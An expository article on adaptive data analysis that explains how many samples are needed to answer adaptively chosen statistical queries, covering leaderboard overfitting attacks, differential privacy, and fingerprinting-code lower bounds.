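# How many samples are needed to answer adaptively chosen statistical queries

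## Statistical queries, samples and adaptive choice

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that a developer keeps separate from the training data to estimate how often a classifier will be right on new examples. The estimate is sound for a single classifier, but in practice developers reuse the same test set many times, and each new classifier depends partly on the scores of earlier ones. Adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and theoretical computer science, studies the general case, in which an analyst asks a series of questions about one data set, chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and wants every answer to hold for the population the data came from. The field's central problem is how much data this requires.

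A statistical query is a request for the average of a bounded function q of one record over the population P, the unknown probability distribution from which records are drawn. This average is written q(P). The sample S consists of n records drawn independently from P, and the average of q over S is written q(S). Every evaluation of a classifier's accuracy is a statistical query. For a classifier f and an example x with correct label y, q(x, y) is 1 if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of f is then q(P), and its score on a test set S is q(S), which is one possible answer to the query. Means, correlations and error rates fit the same form once the function is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

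Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries* (1993) for a different purpose. He wanted learning algorithms that still work when some training labels are wrong, and he got them by not letting the algorithm see individual examples. The algorithm can only query the probability of an event, with a chosen error tolerance α, and it receives some number within α of the true probability. Kearns showed that practically every class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable from examples is also learnable this way. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, are a proven exception. Because the model covers so many learning problems, it is a reasonable stand-in for data analysis in general.

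In that model the answers are accurate by definition. A real system has only its n records to go on.

### The accuracy game

The algorithm that holds the sample and answers the queries is the mechanism (the early papers call it an oracle), and whoever chooses the queries is the analyst. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, state what the mechanism has to achieve as a game between the two:

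1. The analyst picks a population P.
2. The mechanism receives n records drawn independently from P. The analyst does not see them.
3. For k rounds, the analyst sends a query and the mechanism returns a number. Each query may depend on all the earlier queries and answers.
4. The mechanism succeeds if every one of its k answers lies within α of the population value.

A mechanism is accurate for k adaptive queries if it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ against every analyst, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure.

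The game lets the analyst choose both the population P and the queries in order to represent the worst case, not to model how a scientist behaves. The mechanism does not know P, and its guarantee must hold for every P and every way the queries might arise, including a sequence of queries that happens to suit that population badly.

In step 4, an answer must be close to q(P). Being close to q(S) would be trivial, since the mechanism can compute q(S) exactly.

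### Queries fixed in advance

Suppose first that the analyst must choose all k queries before the sample is drawn. The mechanism can then report plain sample averages, and the number of records it needs follows from two standard facts.

Hoeffding's inequality deals with one query. For a fixed q, the numbers q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean q(P). The probability that their average misses the mean by more than α is then small:

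Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ 2·exp(−2α²n)

The union bound extends this to the whole list. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any of the k averages is off by more than α is at most 2k·exp(−2α²n). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2α²)

For 10,000 classifiers, an accuracy of one percentage point (α = 0.01) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), 2k/δ is 400,000. Its natural logarithm is about 12.9, and dividing that by 2α² = 0.0002 gives about 64,500 records. One classifier alone would need about 18,400, so 10,000 classifiers need only about three and a half times as many records as one. Each doubling of the number of classifiers adds about 3,500 records, whereas halving α quadruples n.

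Preregistration, the practice in the empirical sciences of committing to an experimental set-up in advance, puts a researcher in this position. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes preregistration as the standard proposal for coping with adaptivity by discouraging it.

### Where the derivation breaks

If the analyst sees each answer before choosing the next query, only the first query is sure to be independent of the sample. The second can depend on the first answer, which the mechanism computed from the sample, so a different sample could have led to a different query. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the query is fixed independently of the sample. Given that the analyst asked q₂, the values q₂(x₁), …, q₂(xₙ) need not behave like independent draws with mean q₂(P), so the bound 2·exp(−2α²n) no longer follows. The union bound still holds, because it applies to any events,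 but only the first of the k probabilities it adds up is known to be small.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also attributes the problem to the developer choosing the second classifier after seeing how the first one did on the test set. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, describe a system that tells developers when a test set is no longer reliable. They derive the formula above for a series of models but reject it for their system, because each model depends on feedback on earlier models.

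As an extreme case, let q be 1 on the records in the sample and 0 on all others. If the population is large and no single record is common, q(P) is close to 0, while q(S) is 1. Such a query exists for every sample. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which only guarantees that any fixed query is inaccurate on few samples. At the start, the analyst cannot write down this query because they don't know which records the mechanism holds. But answers computed from the sample carry information about it, and the analyst may be able to use them to reconstruct the sample. The theory has to determine how many answers that takes.

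Letting queries depend on earlier answers does no harm when the analyst picks them from a fixed list. Suppose a developer has 10,000 finished classifiers and uses the scores so far to decide which to test next. The calculation above covers all 10,000, so 64,500 records are enough whatever the order of the tests. Kearns used this argument to answer every query of a learning algorithm from one shared sample, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries the algorithm could ask. The argument is not useful when the analyst can ask any query. Records of d bits allow 2^(2^d) different yes-or-no queries, and the logarithm of that number is of order 2^d. With d = 100, the formula gives a sample size of more than 10³³ records.

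### Fresh records for every query

The textbook remedy, which is safe, is to use each record only once. The mechanism splits its sample into k blocks and answers the j-th query from the j-th block alone. That query may depend on everything in the earlier blocks, but it is independent of the block that answers it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Each block must be large enough that the error exceeds α with probability at most δ/k, which makes it as large as the entire sample for a fixed list of k queries. The total is k·ln(2k/δ)/(2α²) records.

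| Queries (k) | Records, list fixed in advance | Records, fresh block for each query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| 100 | 41,500 | 4.15 million |
| 10,000 | 64,500 | 645 million |
| 1,000,000 | 87,500 | 87.5 billion |

(Both columns take α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.)

Fewer blocks are needed if the queries come in batches. Kearns used this approach to adapt an algorithm that picks relevant variables one at a time. Queries within a stage share a sample, and each new stage gets a fresh one because its queries depend on the variables already selected. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls a sequence r-round adaptive if it divides into r batches and no query depends on the answers to others in its batch. A fixed list has one round, and a fully adaptive sequence of k queries has k. Ten thousand queries in ten rounds would need ten blocks of 64,500 records, or 645,000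 in all, which a well-funded project might be able to collect. However, the mechanism has to know where each round begins, and an analyst who reacts to every score still needs a fresh block for each query.

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Roth (2014) judged fresh data too expensive in many applications and observed that people therefore reuse even the data they have set aside for testing. They asked how many adaptively chosen statistical queries a mechanism can answer correctly from n samples. Hardt and Ullman looked for limits on this number. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, credit these two papers with the first formal model of the general problem.

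### The square root of the number of queries

For a constant accuracy, answering k adaptive queries takes on the order of √k samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is between the two columns of the table. Dwork and colleagues achieved roughly this rate by adding random noise to each answer. Hardt and Ullman proved a first lower bound of order k^(1/3), and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) raised it to order √k.

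A dataset of n samples supports about n² adaptive queries, so ten times as many samples support a hundred times as many queries. Using a fresh block of samples for each query would allow only about ten times as many. If the queries are fixed in advance, their number can grow exponentially in n.

The statement describes how the number of records needed grows with k. It leaves out constant factors and the dependence on α, so √k is not itself the number of records needed. For 10,000 queries, √k is 100, while even the fixed list needed 64,500 records. Going from 10,000 queries to a million multiplies √k by ten but raises the requirement for a fixed list by a little over a third. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) calls the difference an exponential gap, which is literally correct because √k is an exponential function of log k.

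To prove the upper bound, we give one mechanism and show that it succeeds for every population and every analyst. To prove a lower bound on the number of samples, we construct an attack on an arbitrary mechanism that has too few records. The attack consists of a population and a strategy for choosing queries that, with substantial probability, cause the mechanism to give at least one answer that is off by more than α.

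The lower bound rules out a guarantee, given before the questions are known, that the answers to far more than n² questions will be accurate however the questions are chosen. It therefore doesn't predict how any particular developer will fare. A developer who tries one sensible modification after another, with no wish to mislead, may use a test set to answer far more than n² questions and get a good answer every time, even from plain averages.

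"Arbitrary mechanism" also needs a qualification. Steinke and Ullman's main theorem covers only mechanisms that run in polynomial time, and its proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptographers routinely make this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A second theorem needs neither condition, but it applies only when each record is very long, on the order of n² bits. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because Dwork and colleagues also gave a slow mechanism that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries when records are short enough relative to the sample.

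For another decade, it remained unknown how the number of samples needed grows as α shrinks. Early methods used more samples at high accuracy than the lower bound required. In November 2026, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues) closed this gap with a mechanism that needs about √k/α + 1/α² samples, again up to logarithmic factors.

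## Answering with exact averages and answering with noise

The simplest mechanism answers every query q with the sample average q(S). Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, scores its public leaderboards this way. It withholds the correct labels of a test set, and participants submit predicted labels and can use the score they receive to prepare their next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant can climb such a leaderboard with random guesses.

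### The majority-vote attack

Suppose there are two possible labels and n test examples. In a slightly strengthened form of the attack, the participant does the following:

1. Submit k labellings, choosing every label by a coin flip.
2. Take each labelling that scored below one half and flip all its labels. This turns a score of s into 1 − s, so there is no need to submit it again.
3. Give each example the label that most of the k labellings now assign to it, and submit the result.

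In the accuracy game, each labelling is a classifier that assigns a random label to every possible example, in the test set or not. The scores carry no information about examples outside the test set, so the final classifier is right on half of them. If the population is large, the classifier's true accuracy is 50%.

Its score on the test set is higher. A random labelling agrees with the correct labels on n/2 examples on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so its score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) around 1/2. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the flips, the average score is therefore 1/2 + 0.4/√n, which is also the probability that a given labelling is right on a given test example.

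The k labellings vote independently on each example. If a right vote counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the sum of the votes has a mean of 0.8k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability

Φ( 0.8·√(k/n) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the score the participant can expect.

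| Random labellings submitted (k) | Expected score on 10,000 test examples | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 94% | 50% |

With 10,000 test examples, a flipped labelling scores 50.4% on average, and even the best of 1,000 will usually score below 52%. The gain comes from combining them, since a majority vote of all 1,000 scores 60%. A larger test set only slows the attack down. For a fixed list of 10,000 classifiers, 64,500 records are enough to estimate every classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point. On a test set of that size, the worthless majority-vote classifier would still score about 62% after 10,000 submissions.

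Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive choice is enough to do all this damage.

Blum and Hardt discarded the labellings that scored badly instead of flipping them, which left about half as many votes. They tried this on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The participant did not need to know which 4,000. The public score improved steadily with the number of submissions, while the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. They also proved that the attack works whenever the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which could interfere with the attack only if the test set had more than ten billion examples.

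An analyst can make the same error without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst who has n records with d attributes and wants to combine the attributes into one informative score. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, flips the sign of those with negative averages, then adds them all up and divides by √d. If every attribute is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score's true mean is also 0, but its average on the sample is about 0.8·√(d/n). The constant is the same as in the attack, for the same reason. With as many attributes as records, the analyst would report an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations where there is none.

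### What sample averages can guarantee

For small z, Φ(z) is about 1/2 + 0.4z, so the attack inflates the score by about 0.32·√(k/n). The inflation exceeds α once k is larger than about 10α²n. A mechanism that reports sample averages therefore needs at least about k/(10α²) records, which grows in proportion to k.

If the mechanism reports the averages exactly, no number of records is enough. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* notes in a footnote that two queries can then be enough to produce an arbitrarily bad answer, because the first answer can encode the entire data set. For instance, an analyst can number the possible records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let q take the value (n+1)^(−j) on record j. The j-th digit after the point of n·q(S), written in base n + 1, is the number of times record j occurs in the sample. The analyst reads off the sample and then asks the query that is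 1 on those records and 0 elsewhere.

Rounding prevents this and makes a guarantee possible. Suppose each answer can take only m different values. Fix the analyst's strategy, including the outcomes of any coins the analyst tosses. The first query is then fixed. There are at most m possible second queries, one for each answer to the first, at most m² possible third queries, and so on. In total, fewer than m^k queries could ever come up. They form a tree that someone who knew the strategy could write down before the sample is drawn, so it counts as a fixed list, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to it:

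Pr[ some query in the tree has |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ 2·m^k·exp(−2α²n)

This is at most δ if n ≥ (k·ln m + ln(2/δ)) / (2α²). The number of queries in the tree is exponential in k, so its logarithm is proportional to k.

Rounding uses up a little of the allowed error. If the mechanism rounds to the nearest multiple of α/10, there are at most 10/α + 1 possible answers, and the sampling error must stay below 0.95α. For α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 queries, this gives about 383 million records, compared with 645 million for fresh blocks. In the worst case, then, reusing the whole sample for every answer reduces the number of records by less than half.

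Together, the attack and the guarantee show that n must be of order k/α², apart from a logarithmic factor. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* gives an error of order √(k/n), with no logarithm, for suitably rounded averages when there are two or more rounds of queries. The same counting argument gives much better results when most answers are predictable, because the tree then has few branches. Blum and Hardt use it this way to analyse a leaderboard that repeats its previous score unless a submission is clearly better.

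### Every deterministic mechanism fails early

Answering with rounded averages is a deterministic mechanism, meaning that the same sample and the same queries always produce the same answers. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that no deterministic mechanism does much better if the analyst has unlimited computing power. For every deterministic mechanism with n records, they construct a population and an analyst that force an error above 0.1 within O(n log n) queries, with probability at least 9/10. Transcript counting shows that rounded averages can handle a number of queries proportional to n at constant accuracy, so they are within a logarithmic factor of the best deterministic mechanism.

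The attack is easiest to follow for a natural mechanism, which looks only at the values a query takes on the records in its sample. Let the population be uniform over N = 20n records, numbered 1 to N. The analyst knows the mechanism's program, which uses no random numbers, and so can compute its answer for each of the N^n possible samples. After each answer from the mechanism, the analyst rules out the samples on which the program would have answered differently. The analyst wants queries that eliminate a constant fraction of the remaining samples whatever the answer.

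Threshold queries make this possible. The query q_j is 1 on records 1 to j and 0 on the rest, so its population average is j/N. An accurate mechanism must answer close to 0 for q₀ and close to 1 for q_N. As j increases, the program's answer must therefore move from below 1/2 to above 1/2 on most of the remaining samples.

The samples cannot all switch at the same j. The queries q_(j−1) and q_j differ only on record j, so a natural mechanism whose sample lacks that record receives the same input for both. Only samples containing record j can change sides at that step. If each record appears in few of the remaining samples, some threshold query must split them into two large groups, one that would produce an answer above 1/2 and one that would produce an answer below 1/2. The analyst asks that query, and the answer eliminates one of the groups.

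In later rounds, some records may belong to at least 80% of the remaining samples. Cohen and colleagues call these records common. The analyst sets the query to 1 on them from the start, so no step in the sequence changes them. Each sample has only n records, so at most 1.25n records can be common. This is a sixteenth of the population, and the first threshold query still has a population average close to 0.

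With this adjustment, each accurate answer eliminates at least a tenth of the remaining candidate samples. After about n·ln(20n)/ln(10/9) queries, only the true sample is left. For n = 1,000 this is at most about 94,000 queries, compared with n² = 1,000,000. The analyst can then ask one query that is 1 only on the sample and another that is 1 everywhere. A natural mechanism receives only ones in both cases and must give the same answer, although the population average is at most 1/20 for the first query and exactly 1 for the second.

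A general mechanism can also look at a query's values outside its sample. Earlier lower-bound proofs encrypted the values so that the mechanism could decrypt only those for its own records. Encryption is not enough here, because a deterministic mechanism could use the encrypted text in place of random numbers. Cohen and colleagues instead hide each of the 20n records at a random position in a very long row of decoys, which never occur in the population, and assign random bits as the query's values on the decoys. When the row is long enough, changing the query's value at one record's position has almost no effect on the distribution of the mechanism's answers over the samples that lack that record. The analyst can therefore choose consecutive threshold queries so that the answers on those samples almost always stay on the same side of 1/2. This requires each record to be on the order of n²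 log n bits long. Cohen and colleagues obtained this part of the proof with ChatGPT, then edited and verified it.

The attack also works on mechanisms that use a limited number of random bits. If the mechanism uses b random bits, the analyst treats them as an unknown part of the sample, which gives 2^b·N^n possibilities. Each query eliminates a constant fraction of these, so the attack takes O(n log n + b) queries. A mechanism therefore needs n² random bits, up to logarithmic factors, to answer around n² queries, and known mechanisms use about that many.

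An attacker must be tailored to the deterministic mechanism it targets. A randomized mechanism is a random choice among deterministic ones, so a single attacker that defeated every deterministic mechanism within n log n queries would also defeat every randomized one. This is impossible because some randomized mechanisms can answer about n² queries.

No real analyst could carry out the halving attack. For n = 1,000, it begins with a list of 20,000^1,000 samples, a number with more than 4,300 digits. Against analysts limited to polynomial time, a deterministic mechanism can replace random numbers with pseudorandom ones. Records drawn independently are equally likely to arrive in any order, and this order provides random bits. Cohen and colleagues divide part of the sample into blocks, compare the first half of each block with the second half in alphabetical order, and record a 1 or a 0 depending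 on which comes first. This gives about √n fair bits. (If nearly all the records are identical, the bits may not be available, but then the mechanism can answer every query with its value on the dominant record.)

A pseudorandom generator stretches this short string into a long one. The generator is a deterministic algorithm whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. A randomized mechanism then uses the long string as its random bits and answers queries from the other half of the sample. If an efficient analyst could make the mechanism fail with these bits when it would have succeeded with truly random ones, the analyst and the mechanism together would efficiently distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the definition. Such generators, like one-way functions, are assumed to exist, but no one has proved it.

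### What noise does to the attack

A randomized mechanism can add an independent normal random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each sample average. The effect on the majority-vote attack is easy to calculate. The score of a random labelling varies by only 1/(2√n), and the attack depends on telling scores slightly above one half from scores slightly below it. With the noise added, many labellings end up on the wrong side, and the expected score of the majority falls to

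Φ( 0.8·√(k/n) / √(1 + 4nσ²) )

With 10,000 test examples and noise of two percentage points (σ = 0.02), 1,000 labellings raise the score to 52%, compared with 60% when the answers are exact averages, and 10,000 labellings raise it to 58%, compared with 79%. The drawback is that each reported score is typically off by about two points.

When the noise is much larger than the natural variation of the scores, the expression in brackets is close to 0.4·√k/(nσ). This has n where the formula for exact averages has √n, so the number of records needed to resist the attack grows as √k rather than k. If the participant submits 10,000 labellings and the organizer wants to keep the inflation below one percentage point, exact averages require about ten million test examples. Adding noise of one percentage point to each score reduces the requirement to about 160,000.

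This only covers one attack, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the distribution of a mechanism's output. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a statistical agency or company analyses. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, η)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one record and any set R of outputs,

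Pr[ M(S) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(S′) ∈ R ] + η

The second parameter, η, is a tiny allowance for exceptional cases. The literature calls it δ, but here δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0, replacing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* calls the same condition max-KL stability, because it is useful even when nobody needs privacy. The paper credits the computer scientist Frank McSherry with first suggesting the connection to generalization.

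Adding normal noise to a sample average satisfies the definition. A query takes values between 0 and 1, so replacing one of n records changes q(S) by at most 1/n. The answers before and after the replacement therefore have normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means at most 1/n apart. If σ is much larger than 1/n, these distributions almost coincide, and the answer is private with ε of order 1/(nσ), apart from a factor that depends logarithmically on η.

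Two properties of the definition make it suitable for adaptive queries. The first is that nothing an analyst does with a private output can make it less private, as long as the analyst has no other access to the sample. Older notions of stability in learning theory lack this property. The analyst bases the next query on earlier private outputs, so that query is also private, however elaborate the reasoning behind it. Dwork and colleagues can therefore treat the analyst and the mechanism as a single private algorithm that takes a sample and outputs a query.

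The second property is that privacy degrades slowly over many answers. Suppose that each of k answers is ε₀-private. For a given answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under S and its probability under S′. It lies between −ε₀ and ε₀, and the total for all the answers is the sum of k such terms. The simplest bound adds up the worst cases and gives kε₀. However, the individual terms are positive about as often as negative, with an average of order only ε₀², so the sum behaves like a random walk with a slight drift. Except with probability η′, the total is at most

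ε = √(2k·ln(1/η′))·ε₀ + k·ε₀·(e^(ε₀) − 1)

This holds even if the analyst chooses each query based on earlier answers. With ε₀ = 0.001, k = 10,000 and η′ = 10⁻⁶, the simple sum is 10, which guarantees practically nothing, while the formula gives 0.54.

The improvement from k to √k depends on the allowance for exceptional cases. For η = 0, Dwork and colleagues add up the worst cases and get a sample size of order k/α², which is no better than using fresh data.

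### Why privacy implies generalization

Suppose that a private algorithm reads the sample S and outputs a query q. Choose one record x from the sample, draw a new record x′ from the population, and compare the average values of q(x) and q(x′). If the algorithm had received x′ in place of x, then x would have been independent of its output, just like a new record. Privacy ensures that this replacement barely changes the distribution of q. The average value of q(x) is therefore at most e^ε times the average value of q(x′), plus η. Repeating this for every record in the sample, and using the corresponding lower bound, gives

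| E[q(S)] − E[q(P)] | ≤ e^ε − 1 + η

where E denotes the average over the random sample and the algorithm's random numbers. For small ε, the right-hand side is about ε + η. An algorithm with ε = 0.01 and negligible η can thus produce a query whose sample average exceeds its population average by at most one percentage point in expectation. The query that is 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere has a gap close to 1, so no algorithm with small ε can usually output it.

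All k answers must be accurate with high probability, and a bound on the average gap does not guarantee this. Dwork and colleagues obtained the guarantee by bounding higher moments of q(S). Their theorem requires η to be exponentially small in 1/α. Meeting this condition takes more noise, so their sample size was of order √k/α^2.5.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* removes the extra factor with a thought experiment. Suppose a mechanism gives an inaccurate answer with probability greater than β. The experiment runs the whole game about 1/β separate times, each with its own sample. A monitor with access to the population then examines every query and answer from all the runs and outputs the query with the largest error and the index of its run.

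Replacing one record affects only one of the runs, so the monitor is as private as the mechanism. With about 1/β runs, the chance that at least one contains a bad answer is more than one half. If the mechanism is also sample-accurate, meaning its answers stay close to q(S), a bad answer implies a large gap between q(S) and q(P). The monitor's query would then have an average gap of at least α/4. But a multi-sample version of the inequality above limits this average gap to α/8, so no such mechanism exists.

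The resulting transfer theorem says that a mechanism's answers are all within α of the population values, with probability at least 1 − β, under two conditions:

- Its answers to all k queries together are private with ε = α/64 and η = αβ/32.
- Its answers are within α/8 of the sample averages, except with probability αβ/16.

Neither condition mentions the population, so a designer can check both without knowing anything about it.

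In 2020 Christopher Jung, Katrina Ligett and colleagues gave a simpler proof that needs no monitor. They imagine drawing a second sample from the conditional distribution of the first, given all the queries and answers. The second sample has the same statistical relationship to the answers as the first, so if the answers are close to the first sample's averages, they are also close to the second's. The answers must therefore be close to the expected sample averages given the queries and answers, and privacy keeps these expected averages close to the population values.

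### The square-root rate

The number of records needed, ignoring constants and logarithms, now follows in four steps. Gribelyuk and colleagues give a short version of the same derivation.

1. The answers have to stay within about α of the sample averages, so the mechanism can add noise of size σ ≈ α.
2. Replacing one record moves a sample average by at most 1/n, so a single answer is private with ε₀ ≈ 1/(nσ) ≈ 1/(nα).
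3. By the composition formula, k answers together are private with ε ≈ √k·ε₀ ≈ √k/(nα).
4. The transfer theorem requires ε to be at most about α. Solving √k/(nα) ≤ α for n gives n ≥ √k/α².

Equivalently, the error with n samples and k queries is of order k^(1/4)/√n, compared with √(k/n) for rounded averages. At a fixed accuracy, this mechanism can answer about n² queries. It is also fast, because each answer only requires computing one sample average and drawing one random number.

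The constants are large, however. For 10,000 queries with α = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the two conditions above require about three billion records for noise, nearly five times as many as for fresh blocks. At a million queries, noise needs about 34 billion records and fresh blocks 87.5 billion. Under this proof, noise therefore needs fewer records only when there are hundreds of thousands of queries. The majority-vote attack stops working at around 160,000 records for 10,000 queries, which suggests that the true requirement may be far lower, but other attacks could be stronger.

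Experiments show that the best method also depends on how the queries build on each other. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* compared several mechanisms on two simulated analyses. The first computed the correlations of 400 attributes with a label and then used all of them to construct one final query. The final answer had a large error without protection, and splitting the data into parts reduced it the most. In the second analysis, each of 400 queries depended on the earlier answers, and adding Gaussian noise worked well.

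Guy Blanc proved in 2023 that a mechanism can answer each query from a new random subset of its sample instead of adding normal noise to the result. The random choice of records hides the rest of the sample well enough, as long as each answer consists of only a few bits.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* showed that the link between privacy and generalization could not be tightened further, and that no differentially private mechanism could use substantially fewer samples. Improving the dependence on α in √k/α² therefore required a different approach, which the mechanism of November 2026 provided.

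### Exponentially many queries

When the set of possible records is finite and known, a mechanism can answer far more than n² queries. Private multiplicative weights, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2010 to answer queries about private databases, works by maintaining a guess at the distribution of the data. The guess starts out uniform, with equal weight on every possible record. For each query, the mechanism calculates the average under its current guess and compares this privately with the sample average:

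- If the two are close, it reports the average under its guess. The sample has then revealed almost nothing beyond the fact that the guess was good enough.
- If they are far apart, it reports the sample average with noise added and corrects the guess. When the guess was too low, it multiplies the weights of records on which the query is large by a factor slightly above 1, and when the guess was too high, by a factor slightly below 1. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

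Only the corrections use up a significant amount of privacy, and there cannot be many of them. The distance between the guess and the data, measured by relative entropy, is at most log|X| at the start, where |X| is the number of possible records. Each correction reduces this distance by an amount of order α², and it can never become negative, so the mechanism makes at most about log|X|/α² corrections, however many queries the analyst asks.

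Putting this number in place of k in √k/α² gives √(log|X|)/α³. Checking all k queries with noisy comparisons adds a factor of log k, so the sample size is of order

√(log|X|) · log k / α³

which is the bound in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. The number of queries now appears only through its logarithm, as it does for a list fixed in advance. If each record consists of d yes-or-no attributes, log|X| is proportional to d, and the sample only has to grow with √d. Compared with independent noise, the method saves records once k is larger than about d/α², ignoring logarithms. For 100 attributes and an accuracy of one percentage point, this is about a million queries.

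The obstacle is computation, because the mechanism stores a weight for every possible record and goes through all the weights to answer a query. With 100 attributes there are 2^100 weights, or about 10³⁰, and each further attribute doubles the number.

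## How a fingerprinting code traces the records in a sample

The halving attack works on deterministic mechanisms but fails against a mechanism that adds fresh noise to each answer, because almost any sample could then have produced almost any answer. But even a noisy answer gives a little evidence about which records are in the sample. A fingerprinting code is a way of choosing queries so that this evidence adds up until it identifies a record. Hardt and Ullman base their lower bounds on such codes, as do Steinke and Ullman.

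### Watermarks and pirates

Fingerprinting codes come from copy protection. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how a distributor of software, music or video can trace an unauthorized copy to the customer who leaked it. If pirates work alone, the distributor only needs to hide a different pattern of marks in each copy. But a group of pirates can compare their copies, find the places where they differ, and alter the marks there. They cannot find a mark that is the same in all their copies, so it survives in whatever they release.

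A fingerprinting code is a random table of bits, written as +1 and −1, with one row for each of N users and one column for each of ℓ marks. A group of n users sees its own rows and merges them into a single row. The merged row is consistent if it agrees with the group in every column where all the members have the same bit. In the other columns, the group can choose either bit. A tracing algorithm then receives the merged row and the full table. It has to name a member of the group and should almost never name anyone else.

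Simple tables do not work. If column i is +1 for user i and −1 for everyone else, at least one of any two pirates has −1 in every column, so they can write −1 everywhere and leave no trace. If the distributor instead chooses every bit by a fair coin flip, thirty pirates agree in only about one column in 500 million, so they can release a random row. A good table needs many columns in which even a large group is likely to agree, and it must not have a default bit that the group can always write.

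### Records as users and queries as columns

The accuracy game has the same structure when the population is uniform over N possible records.

| Copy protection | Accuracy game |
|---|---|
| Distributor | Analyst |
| User | Possible record |
| Group of pirates | Records in the sample |
| Column of the table | Query |
| User's bit in a column | Value of the query on that record |
| Merged bit | Mechanism's answer, rounded to +1 or −1 |

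A query's average now lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst rounds each answer to +1 or −1 according to its sign. Suppose for the moment that the mechanism's answers are close to the averages on its own sample. If a query is +1 on every record in the sample, its sample average is 1, so any answer with an error below 1 rounds to +1. The rounded answers are therefore consistent, even if the mechanism is otherwise very inaccurate.

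The pirates in a fingerprinting code see only their own rows of the code. A natural mechanism is restricted in the same way, because its answers can depend only on each query's values on the sample. For other mechanisms, the analyst has to use encryption to hide the query's values on points outside the sample.

### Drawing the table and keeping score

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, solved the problem of the default bit by giving each column its own random bias. In the form that Steinke and Ullman use, the code handles each column as follows:

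1. Draw a bias p between 0 and 1 with probability density 1/(π·√(p(1−p))), and keep it secret.
2. Give each user the bit +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, independently of the other users.
3. Obtain the merged bit a.
4. Add a·φ(c) to the score of each user, where c is the user's bit and φ is defined by

φ(+1) = √((1−p)/p) and φ(−1) = −√(p/(1−p))

At the end, the tracing algorithm accuses every user whose score exceeds a threshold σ.

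The density of the biases is highest near 0 and 1. About a fifth of the columns have a bias below 0.1 and another fifth have one above 0.9, so the records in even a large group often all have the same value in a column. To draw such a bias, one can pick an angle between 0 and 90 degrees at random and square its sine.

The function φ standardizes the bit, so φ(c) has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the bias. It also gives more weight to rare bits. If p = 0.1, few users have +1, so a user who has it gains three points when the merged bit is +1, while a user with −1 gains only a third of a point when the merged bit is −1.

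### An example with three users

Suppose the sample consists of users 1 and 2, user 3 is outside it, and the mechanism always copies user 1's bit. This strategy is consistent because the answer matches both users' bits whenever those bits agree. The value of φ is +1 or −1 for a bias of 0.5, 2 or −0.5 for a bias of 0.2, and 0.5 or −2 for a bias of 0.8.

| Column | Bias | Bits of users 1, 2, 3 | Answer | Points for users 1, 2, 3 |
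|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +, −, + | + | 1, −1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −, −, + | − | 0.5, 0.5, −2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +, −, + | + | 0.5, −2, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −, −, − | − | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | +, −, − | + | 2, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Total | | | | 5, −2, 0 |

User 1 gains points in every column because the answer always matches that user's bit. With a threshold of 4, the algorithm accuses user 1 and nobody else. However, five columns are too few for a reliable accusation, because given these answers, a user outside the sample would have a 3.2% chance of exceeding the threshold.

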